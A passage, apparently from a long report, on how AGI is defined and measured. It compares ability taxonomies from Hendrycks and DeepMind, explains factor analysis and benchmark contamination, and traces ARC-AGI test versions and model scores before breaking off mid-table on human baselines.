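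Neither company's announcement mentions AGI. Willison and the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* both infer from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applies. Brockman's remark in September that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract supports them. If the October 2025 terms had still applied when Astra launched, a formal declaration of AGI would have sent the question to the panel. Instead, OpenAI's president could announce an AGI era without any contractual consequence.

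None of these company announcements included the contract's definition of AGI, the panel's membership, its criteria or the size of the cap. Outsiders therefore never learned how an expert panel with a real decision to make would have tested a system for AGI.

### The argument that AGI is already here

In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models of the time were already AGI. As Morris and colleagues summarise the argument, generality is the key property of AGI, and those models had it because they could discuss many subjects, carry out many kinds of task, work in several languages, handle more than text and "learn" from a few examples in a prompt.

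Morris and colleagues replied that a model needs performance as well as breadth. They rated the same models as Emerging AGI because the models could write code or do mathematics, but not reliably. The disagreement is mostly about how reliable a model must be to count as AGI. The reply depends on how often models made mistakes in 2023, so applying it to a model from 2026 requires current error rates.

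Aguilera Briones examines a stronger version of the claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only if superior performance on a chosen set of tasks counts as AGI. It failed under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which uses the same educated adult for comparison but requires the full range of abilities. It also failed under Chollet's definition, since the best entry in ARC Prize's 2025 competition solved only 24% of the private puzzles. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, which appeared three months after the preprint, make this last objection much weaker.

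Defenders of the claim can answer that the demanding definitions also shift the standard, but by raising it. They can ask why a system that does most of what an educated adult is paid to do should also need human-like memory. Aguilera Briones accepts that this argument has force but points out that it supports preferring one definition and adds no evidence about the systems.

The answer works best against the memory requirement. People with severe amnesia cannot store new long-term memories either, and few would say they lack general intelligence. The answer does not justify choosing the tasks after seeing the results, because a developer can almost always find some list of tasks on which its model beats people.

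### Whether AGI is one thing to measure

A more radical objection is that no definition will work because AGI is not a single thing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that abilities arrive at different times, so there is "no clear finish line". Models in 2024 could solve complex physics problems but could not reliably count the letter r in "strawberry". AI might automate much of the economy before it can fold clothes. The paper proposes that governments instead track a few dangerous abilities: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and AI research without human help.

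Other critics object that "intelligent" is partly a term of praise, and people disagree about which abilities deserve it. Aguilera Briones describes a position on which the lack of an agreed definition is not a defect, because the rival definitions reflect real conflicts over what kind of AI is worth building. On this view, even perfect measurements would not settle the dispute.

Burnell and colleagues propose a way to measure progress without first agreeing on a definition of AGI. They would test ten mental faculties separately and compare a system's performance on each with that of a broad sample of adults. The resulting profiles would distinguish a system that falls below the median person on some faculties from one that beats the median on all ten, and from one that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten.

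A profile answers the objection about uneven abilities well, because it shows the unevenness that a single verdict would hide. It is less useful to someone who needs a yes or no. A contract like Microsoft's, or a law that applied once AGI existed, would still need a threshold, and its drafters would have to defend where they set it. A profile also leaves the dispute over values unresolved, because someone has to choose which abilities to include.

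## Deciding which mental abilities to test

A profile of separate abilities is only as good as the list of abilities it uses. The two most developed lists for AI come from Hendrycks and colleagues, who compare a system with a well-educated adult, and from Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Each list has ten entries drawn from research on people. But the lists differ in whether they include some abilities, such as speed or awareness of one's own thinking, so a system could do well on one and badly on the other.

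### How test results became a map of the mind

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory classifies human mental abilities. Psychologists built it mainly from people's test results, using a statistical method called factor analysis.

The researcher gives a large group of people many different tests and calculates how closely the scores on each pair of tests go together. Suppose that people who know many words also tend to know many facts, and that people who are good at number series also tend to be good at shape puzzles, but that the link between words and shapes is weaker. The researcher then looks for a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that could produce this pattern. In the simplest version, with one factor and all scores put on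 a common scale, each person's score on a test is:

score = loading × factor + remainder

The loading is how strongly the test depends on the factor. The remainder covers luck and whatever is peculiar to that test. If two tests share only this one factor, the correlation between them should equal the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. If the real correlation is much higher, the tests have something else in common, and the researcher adds another factor. Finally, someone looks at the tests that depend most on a factor and decides on a name for it, such as "reasoning".

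Carroll reanalysed more than 400 sets of test results in this way for a book he published in 1993. CHC theory combines his work with Cattell and Horn's. It puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it, and many narrow abilities below those, such as induction or the ability to scan a complicated picture. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow the theory, openly or not. They call it the most empirically validated model of human intelligence and refer readers elsewhere for its limitations. Their co-author Kevin McGrew is a leading CHC theorist, so he is partly judging his own work.

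Factor analysis identifies abilities from differences between people, so it can miss an ability that nearly every healthy adult has. For example, almost everyone can say what they had for breakfast, so answers to that question would barely differ in accuracy and would not reveal a factor. This matters for AI because a language model may lack that kind of ability.

### Ten domains at ten per cent each

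Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities of CHC theory into ten domains. They weighted the domains equally to reward breadth, rather than deriving the weights from factor analysis. They then divided each domain's ten points among narrower abilities and scored GPT-4 and GPT-5 on each.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
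| Reading and writing | Everything from recognising letters to composing a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, working out what others know | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding information in mind and changing it | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0% | 0% |
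| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently without inventing any | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 58%.

Many of the questions are easy for a person. In one, Mary picks up a sealed can of mouldy crisps in a supermarket and walks to the till, and the system must say whether she is likely to know about the mould. Another asks what strategy won Napoleon his South African campaign, to test whether the system will point out that there was no such campaign. A third asks the system to remind the user what was on the shopping list, which is hard for a model because the user mentioned the list in an earlier conversation.

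The points within each domain show where a model lost marks. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth four points, deduction and understanding what others know are worth two each, and planning and adaptation are worth one each. GPT-5 earned full marks for deduction, planning and understanding others, half marks for induction and nothing for adaptation. The sample task for adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by an unstated rule, is told only "right" or "wrong", and has to notice when the rule changes.

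GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Of the 30-point rise, ten points came from seeing and hearing, and another 13 came from reasoning and mathematics. GPT-4 scored zero in both seeing and hearing because the version tested could not process images or sound. Since a third of the rise came from new kinds of input and output, it does not show that something like intelligence doubled.

The zeros for long-term memory storage come from questions that refer to a film the user showed the model last weekend, a person it met yesterday, or a format for balance sheets the user explained earlier in the week. A language model's internal numbers normally stay fixed after training. The model can use anything in the current conversation, but it keeps nothing afterwards unless other software saves the text and puts it into a later prompt. Both models also scored zero out of four for avoiding invented facts,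 which is why their marks for memory retrieval did not change.

In August 2026 the project's web page still gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% is the score of GPT-5, a model from 2025, so it does not measure GPT-6 Astra or show how far current AI is from AGI.

### DeepMind's eight faculties and two combinations

Besides test scores, Burnell and colleagues drew on laboratory experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of thinking. Factor analysis misses an ability that everybody shares, but patient studies can reveal it when an injury has removed it from one person.

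The authors list eight basic faculties:

- Perception is the ability to take in and process information from the senses.
- Generation covers output of every kind, including speech, text, movement and commands to a computer.
- Attention is the ability to concentrate on what matters.
- Learning is the ability to gain knowledge or skill from experience, study or instruction.
- Memory is the ability to store and retrieve information over time.
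- Reasoning is the ability to draw valid conclusions.
- Metacognition includes monitoring and controlling one's own thinking as well as knowing about it.
- Executive functions serve a goal. They include planning, holding back an unhelpful response and switching approach.

Two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, use several of the basic ones together. A doctor making a diagnosis, for example, perceives, remembers and reasons. A system might manage each of these separately but fail to combine them. Burnell and colleagues offer the full list of ten faculties as a hypothesis, and expect a system with a serious weakness in any of them to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

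The list describes what a system can do but not how it does it, a distinction Burnell and colleagues take from the vision scientist David Marr. They left out mechanisms to avoid favouring one way of building AI. A model has no neurons, for example, and need not store a memory as a brain does. They also think testers should assess a whole system, including its built-in tools.

Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of substitutes. They test narrow abilities one at a time because, they say, a system may pass a general task by a "compensatory" strategy, using one strength to cover for a weakness. The difference matters most for memory. An assistant might write notes to a file after every conversation and search the file before the next one. Under DeepMind's approach, it has a memory if it reliably recalls what it needs. An assessor looking for the underlying ability might say that the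 assistant has only found a way to manage without a memory, as people with poor memories do when they keep notes. But an employer who wants to know whether the assistant will remember a client's instructions has little reason to care about this distinction.

Burnell and colleagues have not published a score for any real system. The three profiles in their paper are invented examples.

### Where the lists differ

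| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | A domain of its own | Part of memory |
| Mathematics | A domain of its own | No separate entry; closest to problem solving |
| Memory | Three domains: working memory, storage and retrieval | One faculty |
| Learning | Mostly within memory storage | A faculty of its own |
| Attention | No separate entry | A faculty of its own |
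| Planning and switching approach | Two points within reasoning | Executive functions |
| Metacognition | No entry; avoiding invented facts comes closest | A faculty of its own |
| Social cognition | Two points within reasoning | A composite faculty |
| Speed | A domain of its own | Outside the list, but measured across all of it |
| Physical movement | Excluded on purpose | Part of generation |

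The lists would lead to different conclusions about some systems. The list that Hendrycks and colleagues use gives two points out of 100 to understanding other people and 30 to memory. A model that scored nothing for understanding other people could still score 98% overall. By DeepMind's standard, that model would have a serious weakness in one of ten faculties, and its other results would not make up for it. A model could also score 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' list without any test of how well it can identify the limits of its knowledge.

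The clearest disagreement is over speed. CHC theory includes it because people who are quick at one simple task tend to be quick at others. Burnell and colleagues accept that speed is partly mental, since a good strategy saves time, but a model's speed also depends on its chips and network connection. A company could therefore raise a model's speed score by buying better hardware. Burnell and colleagues would instead record speed alongside every faculty, which seems better because it keeps the information without counting faster hardware as greater mental ability.

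Neither list includes reliability. A model that solves a simple problem four times out of five has the ability in some sense, but few people would trust it with the task. In November 2026 Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduced a reliability test with 544 elementary questions in words and pictures. It measures whether a model answers the questions and slight variations of them correctly every time. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

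### The contest to fill five gaps

DeepMind could not apply its list immediately because existing tests had gaps. In March 2026, it and Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions, launched a public contest to fill the gaps. Burnell and colleagues asked for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entrants had a month to design a test and try it on leading models. The $200,000 in prizes was divided into $10,000 for each of the two best entries on each faculty and $25,000 for each of the four best overall. DeepMind promised the results for 1 June.

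*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes Turn Bench, a prize-winning test of executive functions made up of two sets of simple games. In the farm games, a player decides each turn whether to gather resources by hand or to spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. Partway through, the goal changes, and the player may have to abandon the plan. The battle games are a simplified version of Pokémon in which each side has three creatures and the player has to discover by trial which creatures are strong against which others. Each set has four variants, and a full run covers 100 scenarios of each.

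The author reports how models failed but gives no scores. After spending five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time, a small Claude model wrote that this had been a critical mistake, then concluded that it had to finish what it had started and kept building. An open model, Qwen3-30B, found the best match-up on its third turn but kept retesting the bad ones. By the time it committed, around turn 13, the game had reversed the strengths. The five people who tried the games, all acquaintances, found them trivial, but they are too few to count as a human baseline. Still, the failures do look like failures of planning and flexibility, and the games require only elementary arithmetic.

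The same author had first been drawn to metacognition but disliked the usual method, which is to ask a model how confident it is. A model may give a sensible number and then act inconsistently with it. The author would instead have the model bet. Suppose a right answer wins $1, a wrong one loses $3, and declining to answer wins or loses nothing. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering is worth p − 3(1 − p) dollars on average, which is positive only when p is above 75%. Choosing to answer therefore implies that the model puts its chance of being right above 75%. This assumes that the model understands the bet and tries to maximise its winnings, so a bad result could reflect poor betting as well as poor self-knowledge.

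*MIRROR* (2026), a test of metacognition run on 16 models, suggests that the worry about stated confidence is justified. It describes an earlier study of whether models can predict which questions they know the answer to, and summarises those models as mostly well calibrated, meaning that their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. In its own experiments, *MIRROR* reports a "knowing-doing gap", with about 56% of the tasks in which a model had to act for itself failing silently when nothing outside the model constrained it. If that holds up, a test that only asks models how sure they are will overrate their metacognition.

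*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026*, another contest entry, does include scores, though it does not mention winning anything. It describes a planning test in which the model draws up a staff rota. Ordinary optimisation software can find the best possible rota, so the grader can mark each attempt from 0 to 100. The problems have between 105 and 3,360 slots to fill.

| Model | Small | Medium | Large | Average |
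|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 | 84.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 | 71.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.9 | 73.9 | 39.4 | 71.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 | 63.1 |

The ranking depends on the size of the problem. Claude came last of these four models on the small and medium rotas but second on the large ones. A rota with thousands of slots also tests whether a model can keep track of a very long answer without making mistakes, so the author's claim that the test isolates planning from general reasoning is doubtful. The test also lacks a human comparison, and a person working by hand might do worse than any of the models on the largest rotas. The scores therefore show differences between models but can't yet place any of them on DeepMind's scale.

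According to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion article on a site about software tools, one grand prize went to the company Eros GenAI for GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. The article also repeats a complaint from an internet forum that an AI produced another winning entry. It gives no evidence for this, and a sound test could still have a machine-written description. Users should judge the winning tests by their questions and results rather than by the prizes.

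### Whether human abilities fit a machine

Both lists rest on the assumption that categories that make sense for people also make sense for models. People who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others in the same category, so a psychologist can estimate a broad ability from a few short tests. A model acquires its skills differently, so they may not group together as they do in people.

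GPT-5's marks give some reason for doubt. In auditory processing, it earned all four points for recognising speech but none for hearing individual speech sounds, for rhythm or for musical judgement. In working memory, it had full marks for text and none for sound. It also had perfect marks in mathematics with no ability to store new memories, which people normally need in order to learn mathematics. Still, settling the question takes many models, just as refuting a theory about people in general takes more than one unusual person.

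Ryan Burnell, the DeepMind paper's lead author, had already studied how language models' abilities group together. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao, Conway and colleagues (2023) applied factor analysis to the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks. They found that three factors explained the pattern well, while a single general ability did not. They identified the factors as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling (the basic skill of predicting text).

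Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a much larger sample, 591 models, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They matched 12 tests to four CHC abilities: reasoning, specialist knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, as people do, and they found a strong general factor. But specialist knowledge merged with reading and writing into a single factor, although CHC theory treats them as separate.

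These findings support the human map only in part. The general factor supports it, but larger models did better on that factor, with diminishing returns, so it may largely reflect how much computing power and text each developer used. The merged factor is a bigger problem for Hendrycks and colleagues, who give 10% of their total score to general knowledge and another 10% to reading and writing. If these are one ability in a language model, the total counts it twice.

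Neither study can validate a whole list of mental abilities. Both used text models built before leading systems began to reason at length, and neither tested whether a model could store new memories. Many language models are also made by retraining the same original model, so 591 models provide less information than 591 unrelated people would.

A more demanding check is measurement invariance. A test is invariant across two groups if people or models with the same level of the ability can expect the same score in either group. Without invariance, a gap in scores may come from the test rather than from a difference in ability. GPT-4's marks for reading and writing contain a likely example. It scored zero for recognising letters, and Hendrycks and colleagues attribute its weakness with parts of words partly to its difficulty in handling text below the level of tokens, the chunks into which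 a language model divides its input. A child who can't fill in the missing letter of "do_r" probably reads badly. GPT-4 could summarise a long article and still fail, because it does not receive words as rows of letters. The question therefore measures literacy in the child but something closer to text processing in the model. Neither factor-analytic study could detect this kind of difference, because both compared models only with one another.

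Hendrycks and colleagues reply that people are the only existing example of general intelligence, so there is nothing else to copy. Their method also depends less on the human pattern than it may seem, because it tests the narrow abilities directly. They don't need to assume that a model with good speech recognition has good rhythm, and the marks above show that they did not. The weakness remains within each narrow ability, which a handful of questions has to represent, and in the total, which adds up points as if the domains were distinct.

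Burnell and colleagues call their list of mental abilities "a starting point". They think some parts of human cognition probably won't matter for machines, and they expect to find processes in machines that people do not have. They warn that a score can be wrong if the test doesn't isolate the ability it is meant to measure. They also say that tests of mental abilities cannot replace a trial of the system in the job it is meant to do. Turn Bench is more sceptical and calls it odd to speak of a language model's cognitive abilities. It argues that people and models look comparable from the outside, but that the comparison fails when you look at how each works inside.

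That objection has less force against a list of abilities that deliberately ignores what happens inside a model. It does apply to the usual next step, which is using a planning test to predict how a model will plan in an office. For people, decades of research connect test results with success at work. The Turn Bench paper notes that little such research exists for language models, and admits that its own test doesn't resemble a real job and hasn't been shown to give stable results when the wording changes. DeepMind's plan to give people the same tasks as models would supply the human data needed to check whether a test measures the same thing in both. The check also needs results from many unrelated models, and developers have not built many of those.

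## Writing test questions the system has not seen

A contaminated question may not measure reasoning, because the system might answer it from memory. Test makers try to prevent this by keeping tasks private, writing new ones, varying the format and difficulty, and letting outsiders check their work. ARC Prize has redesigned its ARC-AGI test twice and explained its reasons both times, so the series shows how well these precautions work.

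### How contamination raises a score

Suppose a model can really solve 40% of a test's tasks, but its training text contained the answers to a quarter of them. If the leaked tasks are as hard as the rest, the model gets that whole quarter right, plus 40% of the other three quarters, and scores 55%. In general, if c is the leaked share and a is the score the model would get honestly:

score = c + (1 − c) × a

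Weak models gain the most from leaked questions. The same leak that raises a weak model's score from 10% to 32.5% raises a strong model's score from 80% to only 85%. Contamination therefore makes models look more alike as well as better.

Keeping the tasks private prevents this, but the scores can still reveal information about them. Four ARC-AGI-1 competitions used the same 100 private tasks between 2020 and 2024, and the organisers gave entrants about 10,000 scores on them. An entrant who changes one part of a program and sees the score rise from 30 to 31 learns that the change solves one more hidden task. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) called this a significant risk in *ARC Prize 2024* but did not measure its effect. ARC-AGI-2 has one hidden set for the running leaderboard and another for the final ranking, so entrants get no feedback on the tasks that decide the prize.

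A developer can also get round a private set by training on imitations. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer asks a model to invent and solve puzzles in the style of the test, checks the answers automatically, and trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles. Even if none matches a hidden task exactly, together they can cover the style so thoroughly that little in the real test is new. By 2024 outside researchers had released a collection of 400,000 ARC-like tasks. Such training isn't cheating in the ordinary sense, and it may teach real skill. But the score then reflects enormous practice at one type of puzzle, and Chollet designed the test to measure how well a system copes without that practice.

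### Signs that a model has seen the material

One check is to compare a system's scores on public and hidden tasks. For ARC-AGI-1, Chollet and colleagues treated a result as overfit, meaning tuned to particular tasks, if the two scores differed by more than 10 percentage points. ARC Prize (2024) published both scores for each leading entry. A program by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt scored 42% on the public tasks and 43% on the semi-private ones, which shows no sign of overfitting. Another team scored 62.8% and 47.5%, a gap of about 15 points, so only its lower score is a fair guide to its performance on new puzzles.

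The 10-point rule was rough. With only 100 semi-private tasks, a system that solves about half of them can easily score five points higher or lower by luck. ARC Prize also suspected that the public tasks were easier than the semi-private ones. For ARC-AGI-2, it tested candidate tasks on people and matched the three evaluation sets so that average human accuracy differed by at most one point between them. A large gap between a model's public and hidden scores on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore much better evidence of overfitting.

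A model's written reasoning can also suggest that it has trained on data from a test. Models receive ARC grids as numbers, and ARC Prize's prompt did not mention the test or say which colour each number stood for. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think still correctly identified 3 as green, writing "Target is Green (3)", and 6 as magenta. ARC Prize (2025) concluded that the model had trained on a lot of ARC data. That is probably right, but ARC Prize publishes tasks for models to train on, and knowing that 3 means green does not solve a puzzle. ARC Prize believed that such familiarity was raising scores on both grid tests, but it could not say by how much or whether developers had intended it.

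### Grid puzzles

An ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair, and the solver must apply it to a new grid. If the rule is that objects fall, for example, each pair might show shapes scattered over a grid and then the same shapes resting at the bottom. Every task has a different rule, so a solver cannot answer one by remembering the answer to another. The rules rely on ideas that children acquire early, such as counting and symmetry, and require no language or facts.

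This design made memorising answers much less useful, but it was vulnerable to brute force. Entrants in the 2020 competition wrote libraries of simple grid operations and had a computer try combinations until one reproduced all of a task's examples. The best entry solved only 20% of the private tasks, but the entries together solved 49%, so nearly half the test gave little information about intelligence. Able people could also solve over 97% of the tasks without much effort, which meant the test had too few hard ones.

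### Harder grid puzzles

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The new version kept the grids but removed every evaluation task that an entry had solved in 2020, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* page. The new tasks combine several rules. The paper *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects, and fit each one into the hole of the same shape. In another, the solver stacks shapes on the left or the right according to the colour of their outlines.

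Tasks that combine rules are hard to solve by brute force because the number of possible programs multiplies with each added step. A library of 50 operations gives 50 one-step programs but 6.25 million four-step ones. The winning program from 2020 scored 17.0% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private tasks and 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2's.

### Games without instructions

A grid puzzle gives the solver all the information at the start. In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the player has to act to learn anything. *ARC Prize 2025* calls this the first major format change since 2019. In the game cd82, for example, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a pattern in the top-left corner. Nobody tells the player that the pattern is the goal or which key turns the bucket.

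ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two models played games like this one. By its sixth step in cd82, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had seen one action turn the bucket and another apply paint, but it never combined them into a plan, and it scored zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated the game as one about sand. The models mistook other games for Tetris, Pong or Breakout and wasted moves testing those ideas. Their memories of real games hindered them, which is reasonable evidence that the new games could not be won from memory alone.

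ARC Prize also wanted the games to differ from one another, and it had a practical test for this. Suppose two games each need a 200-line program to solve. If one program of 200 lines or fewer can solve both, the games probably have too much in common.

Each game has several levels of increasing difficulty, which helps expose lucky wins. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while working from the false hypothesis that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects, and the model never recovered. A test with only the first level would have counted the run as a success without revealing the error.

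### Public, semi-private and private sets

| Version | Public tasks | Semi-private | Private | Shortcuts the design targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 800 | 100, added in 2024 | 100 | Remembering answers |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 1,120 | 120 | 120 | Brute-force search; tuning to one reused hidden set |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 25 | 55 | 55 | Training on imitations; wasteful trial and error |

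The fully private sets are for competitions, where entrants' programs run offline. ARC Prize has to send the semi-private tasks to commercial models over the internet, so it requires each company to agree not to keep the data. ARC Prize admits that tasks may still leak slowly and gives this as a reason for releasing a new version roughly every year. A commercial model's verified score therefore comes from the hidden set that is more likely to leak.

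The small public set of games in ARC-AGI-3 is only a demonstration. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on it by replaying moves that people had made, so Nvidia's 100% on the same games is not evidence of general ability. ARC Prize also made the hidden games harder than the public ones and gave them different mechanics, so imitations of the public games are less useful as practice. But testers can no longer use a gap between public and hidden scores to detect overfitting, because even a system that has not overfitted should do worse on the hidden games.

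### Scores up to July 2026

The table gives ARC Prize's semi-private results for some leading models.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 (Medium) | 3.0% | |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Max) | | 0.50% |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 series | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% |

The March 2026 figure comes from the April revision of the ARC-AGI-3 paper. ARC Prize lists three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, in one row and does not say which of them earned each score. Opus 5's two scores come from different reasoning effort settings. The 90.4% is for Max, but ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that a short testing window left time to run ARC-AGI-3 only at High.

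ARC-AGI-2 went from almost impossible to almost solved in 14 months. The starting score of 3.0% was effectively zero, since it amounts to fewer than four of 120 tasks and Chollet and colleagues regarded scores below 5% as noise. Progress was so fast that some writing about it was out of date when published. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, treats broad knowledge and reasoning as independent challenges because language models did well on knowledge exams but remained below 20% on ARC-AGI-2. Opus 4.5 had scored nearly twice that three months before the survey appeared.

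It is hard to tell how much of the rise reflects better reasoning rather than practice on similar puzzles. The GPT-5.6 series scored 92.5% on the grids and 7.78% on the games, as we would expect if much of its skill were specific to the grid format. But the games also require exploration, which the grids do not test, so the gap does not prove that the high grid score came mainly from practice. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offers another explanation, that the test's settings lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

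The ARC-AGI-3 scores are not strictly comparable with each other either. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 1.5% and introduced a new prompt with a clearer invitation to carry notes from one turn to the next. ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models because it would have cost an estimated $40,000, so some of the rise from 0.50% may come from the new wording. The jump from 7.78% to 30.16% in July is a better comparison, since ARC Prize had said it would use the new prompt from then on.

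These results also show why test makers replace saturated tests. On ARC-AGI-1, the oldest test, the GPT-5.6 series and Opus 5 both scored 97.5%, so someone using only that test would have called the models equal. GPT-5.6 led by about two points on ARC-AGI-2, and Opus 5 led by 22 points on ARC-AGI-3, the newest. Only a few weeks later, in September, Astra's results brought ARC-AGI-3 close to saturation too, at least with OpenAI's preferred settings.

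### Errors in the tasks

A task can be new to every model and still be faulty. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of its mathematics test FrontierMath, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest section, Tier 4, went from 50 problems to 43. Scores on the old and new versions aren't directly comparable, even for the same model.

OpenAI found a different fault in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. A model writes a fix for a bug, and automatic checks decide whether it works. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The checks rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of these problems, or about 82, which is 16% of the whole test. The 59.4% rate does not apply to the other 362 problems, because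 OpenAI picked the 138 as the most likely to be faulty.

OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The two faults make each other worse, because a model that remembers the published fix will pass a bad check that may reject another model's own correct fix. Among the best models, whose scores differ by only a few points, a higher score may then reflect memory rather than skill.

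ARC Prize guards against faulty tasks by having people solve them. At least two people had to solve every ARC-AGI-2 evaluation task, which rules out most impossible ones. Reviewers still found small mistakes in a few of the example grids. This kind of check is much harder for advanced mathematics, because few people can solve the problems.

### What outsiders can check

SWE-bench Verified is public, so OpenAI could read the checks and find the faults, but developers could also train models on the problems. ARC Prize's hidden tasks are difficult to train on directly, but an outsider who suspects that a game is unfair or resembles an existing one can't inspect it.

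ARC Prize gives outsiders some ways to assess its tests without seeing the hidden tasks. It publishes its testing code, says that an academic panel validates its methods, and lets anyone play the public games. In ARC-AGI-2, the public evaluation tasks were a good sample of the hidden ones, so outsiders could learn a lot from reading them. The public games in ARC-AGI-3 are a poor sample because ARC Prize deliberately made the hidden games different. This protects the test from imitation but also makes it harder to inspect.

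The independent audit that Burnell and colleagues want would help if the auditor could read the hidden tasks in confidence. A test maker could also publish each hidden set after replacing it. Outsiders would then find mistakes too late to correct the original announcements, but they could still judge how carefully the maker worked.

### The complaint about moving goalposts

Critics of AI tests complain that whenever a system passes one, the makers produce a harder one and say that AGI has still not arrived. ARC Prize replies that each version measures part of the remaining gap between AI and people, and that the gap is by definition "a moving target".

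The dates support ARC Prize, because they show that it did not rush out new tests after systems beat the old ones. Its team began work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021, about three years before OpenAI's o3 became the first system to pass the nominal human score on ARC-AGI-1. It ran a preview contest for ARC-AGI-3 in July 2025, and two months earlier the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 3.0%. The underlying definition, learning new skills as efficiently as a person, has also changed little since 2019.

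The critics have a better case against how ARC Prize interpreted the scores. The 2024 report attributed four years of slow improvement on ARC-AGI-1 to a "lack of progress towards AGI". ARC Prize therefore treated low scores as strong evidence that AGI was distant, but it has never treated high scores as equally strong evidence that AGI is near. This can be consistent, because failing a simple puzzle reveals a weakness while solving it doesn't rule out others, but it is fair only if the test maker says so beforehand. ARC Prize says it did this for ARC-AGI-3 by stating at launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. It has also acknowledged that one of its predictions failed. It had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even in games AI could solve, but the best models no longer do.

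In December 2024, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This gives the series an end point, but it is hard to confirm, because such tasks may exist even if test makers can't think of them.

ARC Prize's next plans may not fit Chollet's rule. The organisation is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself better at improving itself. Neither seems easy for ordinary people. If ARC Prize builds those tests because it has run out of simple tasks that AI can't do, then by Chollet's rule AGI has already been reached.

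## Comparing a system with people and combining the scores

Applying Chollet's rule for recognising AGI requires measuring what ordinary people find easy. The result depends on who takes part, what conditions they work under and whose results the testers count. When systems have scores on several abilities, the choice of how to combine those scores can also reverse the systems' ranking.

### Choosing the people

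Burnell and colleagues propose giving a large sample of people the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, answer format and access to outside tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school (a high-school diploma in the United States). They want educated adults because many abilities that matter in real situations develop fully only in adulthood and through formal education.

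How a system ranks against people can depend heavily on which people are chosen for the comparison. Few adults speak both French and Japanese, so even a poor system for translating between the two would beat 99% of a representative sample, but it might still lose to most professional translators. For specialised skills like this, a better comparison is with skilled adults, the group Morris and colleagues use in their Levels grid. A representative sample suits abilities that every adult uses, such as attention and memory.

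Existing tests use very different groups. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a harness for visual tasks, compares models with people on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | People tested | Human reference |
|---|---|---|
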